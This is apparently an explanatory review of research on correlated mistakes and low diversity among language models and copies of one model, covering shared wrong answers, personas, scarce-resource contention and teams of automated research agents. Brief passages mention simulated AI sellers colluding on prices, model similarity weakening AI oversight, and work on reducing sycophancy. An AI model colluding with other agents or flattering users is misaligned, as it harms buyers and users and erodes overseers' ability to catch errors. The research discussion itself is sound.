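*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, because any two good models will agree on most of the right ones. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

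Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The study's regression predicts that this rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. An organisation that buys the best models from two companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

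Guessing is a low standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. This would inflate the figures most for accurate models, which make fewer real mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that uses the probability each model gives to every option. Their observed agreement is the match probability above, averaged over all the questions. They compare it with the agreement expected from two unrelated models. If the models give the correct answer average probabilities of a and b, and each question has n options, then

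chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1),

because an unrelated model would spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. The similarity score is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose there are five options and each model gives the correct one an average probability of 80%. Chance agreement is then 65%, so an observed agreement of 79% gives a score of (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. A score of zero means the models are no more alike than unrelated ones.

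Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher similarity scores, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. The similarity formula treats all questions as equally hard, so Jo and colleagues' objection applies here too. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the trend, though it may still raise every score.

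Shared training data could be one cause of shared mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that training several models on one dataset can't always stop them from failing together. If the dataset leaves out a rare group of people, every model may misjudge that group, and retraining with fresh randomness won't help. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people misses it 37% of the time, and reducing that risk to 1% takes about 460 people. Retraining does help when the data are good enough and a particular training run was unlucky.

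Forecasting provides weaker evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the website Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers they had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so errors can be correlated even when forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happen, two forecasters who each pick random numbers between 40% and 60% will have errors correlated at about 0.99. Without figures for people on the same questions, 0.77 doesn't show that the models are unusually alike. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average,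 which is better evidence of similarity.

All these questions have right answers, but many collisions involve arbitrary choices, on which different models have less reason to agree. In one informal test, reasoning models from five companies answered 75 short prompts, such as "a capital in Europe", and earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. On average, any two models matched on 43% of the prompts. Paris was an easy choice of capital, but the five didn't all name the same island or moon.

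When trying to differ, pairs of different models drawn from a set of 16 match 8% of the time, compared with 27% for pairs of copies of the same model. At those rates, a group with six copies of each of five models would form about 49 matching pairs, instead of the 117 among 30 copies of one model, so mixing models would prevent more than half of the clashes.

### Does mixing models reduce contention?

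Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If all the firms used one model's ranking, 75% of the applicants would get no interview. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% got none. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Mixing models spread the interviews across many more people, although weaker models' mistakes may account for some of this.

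Other tests give mixed results. In the simulated markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), sellers running different models scored 0.31 on an index of collusion, compared with 0.40 for sellers running the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect depended on which models competed. Markets that included Gemini tended to settle at higher prices, but when Gemini competed with three other models, those three lowered the opening price, and half the runs ended near the competitive level.

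*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate over a limited resource. When their needs were hard to reconcile, every pair of different models did better than the stronger of the two did with a copy of itself. As the needs became more compatible, this advantage shrank and weaker models began to worsen their partners' performance.

### A mixture that overloads scarce places

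Johnson found that diversity can make overload worse. In the experiment, seven agents compete for between one and six places. They run six small models from three families, with one model used twice. Each round has four steps:

1. Each model reads how many agents tried for a place in recent rounds and predicts the next number.
2. Software that knows the capacity turns this prediction into a probability, L, that there will be room.
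3. Each agent has a disposition, d, between 0 and 1, and tries for a place with probability dL + (1 − d)(1 − L).
4. Agents gain or lose a point by the same rule as in Mori and Johnson's bar game.

If L is 80%, an agent with a disposition of 1 follows the forecast and tries 80% of the time. An agent with a disposition of 0 does the opposite and tries 20% of the time.

Johnson compared five kinds of population. In the simplest, identical agents each decide independently whether to try, with probability equal to the number of places divided by seven. In another, identical agents learn by adjusting their dispositions based on their scores. The other three use the different models, one without learning, one with learning, and one with both learning and a rule that lets agents group with others of similar disposition.

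With fewer than four places, the coin-tossers had the least overload and the identical learners had the most. With four or more, the different models that could learn did best, and with five or six places they hardly ever caused an overload.

Johnson attributes the reversal to the size of the groups. Agents usually formed one group of three that followed the forecast and another of three that did the opposite, with one agent left over. Three agents acting together overload two places but fit into four. Without groups, learning can lead even more agents to act together, so grouping helped when places were scarce. In populations of 15, grouping cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when there were six places but raised it by 8.9 points when there were ten.

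A simpler cause probably contributes. The dispositions start out evenly spread around one-half, so followers and contrarians cancel out, and the average probability that an agent tries is ½L + ½(1 − L), which is one-half whatever L is. That rate is too high for two places and lower than it needs to be for five. The table shows how often seven independent agents would cause an overload at each rate.

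| Places | Each agent tries with probability places/7 | Each agent tries half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

Which rate is better changes when the number of places goes from three to four, as in Johnson's results. The 94% for one place is also close to the 91.5% Johnson measured in the population with groups. With five places, agents that try half the time avoid overload partly by leaving places empty, since only 3.5 agents try on average.

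The experiment therefore doesn't show that copies of a language model share scarce places better than a mixture does. Johnson calculated the coin-tossers' results instead of measuring them, and gave them the right rate. Copies that react alike to a shared history are more like the identical learners, which did worst when places were scarce. Johnson suggests that seven electric cars with two charging stations should run identical, cheap software. That would work if each car tossed its own coin at the right rate, but to set that rate the cars would have to know how many others wanted to charge.

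### Do personas change choices?

Giving each agent a different persona, a description of its character or background, is an easy way to make prompts differ. But *Consistent but Biased* (2026) reviews research showing that models that describe themselves in line with their persona on a questionnaire don't necessarily behave that way.

In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), models with ten different personas played three games that offered the same decisions but told different stories. The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in the models' actions as the persona did. Copies working on one project share the same story, so giving them different personas may do little to make them act differently.

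*LUDOBENCH* (2026) found that personas also had weak and unreliable effects on choices in the board game Ludo. A "greedy" persona worked best, probably because it named a concrete goal, advancing towards home. Telling Claude Haiku to play safely backfired. When it could either capture a piece or make a safe move, it captured 88% of the time, up from 66% with a neutral prompt.

A persona may change agents' choices without making them more varied. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), agents with personas favoured an environmentally friendly outcome even where the payoffs favoured another, and that outcome made up more than 99% of the equilibria they reached. Removing the personas let Qwen models choose the other outcome. Rewording a persona sometimes changed the result, but overall the personas pulled agents towards the same choice.

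### Different starting points

Copies can also differ in what they have read and done. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) show how an early choice determines whether copies go on to read and do different things. The researchers ran four copies of a model on each of a set of research questions. The copies usually began with nearly the same search, read the same documents and then made similar searches again. When asked for the number of a NASA award, all four made the same first search, found the same wrong number in an unrelated paper and never corrected the error.

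The researchers then had the model write 16 possible first searches in one reply. A program chose the four that were most different and gave one to each copy. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly rose from 38.6% to 46.0% across five sets of questions. The copies' searches stayed different afterwards, and repeating the procedure at later steps didn't improve the results further. Raising the temperature helped less. On one set of questions, choosing four of the 16 searches at random scored 27.2%, compared with 34.0% for choosing the most different ones.

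Giving copies different starting directions can also keep them apart on longer projects. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week.

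Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared two teams of agents. In one team, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the data. Agents in the other team had no assigned directions and soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The directed team kept exploring different approaches, improved faster and reached a score of 0.97. The undirected team still scored almost three times as high as the humans. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference between the teams.

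It also matters who writes the directions. When Wen and colleagues had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was skewed towards self-training, and the agents made much less progress.

Later work found no lasting benefit from different starting points. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to correct bad behaviour in small models. The agents took the same basic approach in 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

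Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes a direct test of starting points. Some teams received five different ideas from human researchers, one for each agent, while others received one shared idea or none. Each setup was run seven times. At first, the teams with five ideas were as varied as if they had divided their work evenly among 3.7 approaches, compared with 2.8 for teams with one idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the runs, variety in all the teams had fallen to about 1.3 approaches, and their scores were similar.

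The agents could abandon their first idea and see on a shared leaderboard which methods had scored best. Converging on a successful method isn't necessarily a collision, because several agents can improve it in different ways. The teams' scores kept rising as their approaches became less varied. In a single comparison, removing the forum where agents shared their findings lowered the score for reducing sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%.

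To prevent collisions over a resource that only one agent can use, a difference between agents has to determine which resource each agent takes and last until the agent has finished with it. Different starting points aren't enough if the agents can all move to the same place later. Agents running five different models can also collide by all choosing "mvp-game-loop" as a branch name. Giving 30 copies of one model 30 different branch names prevents this if each copy uses the name it receives.
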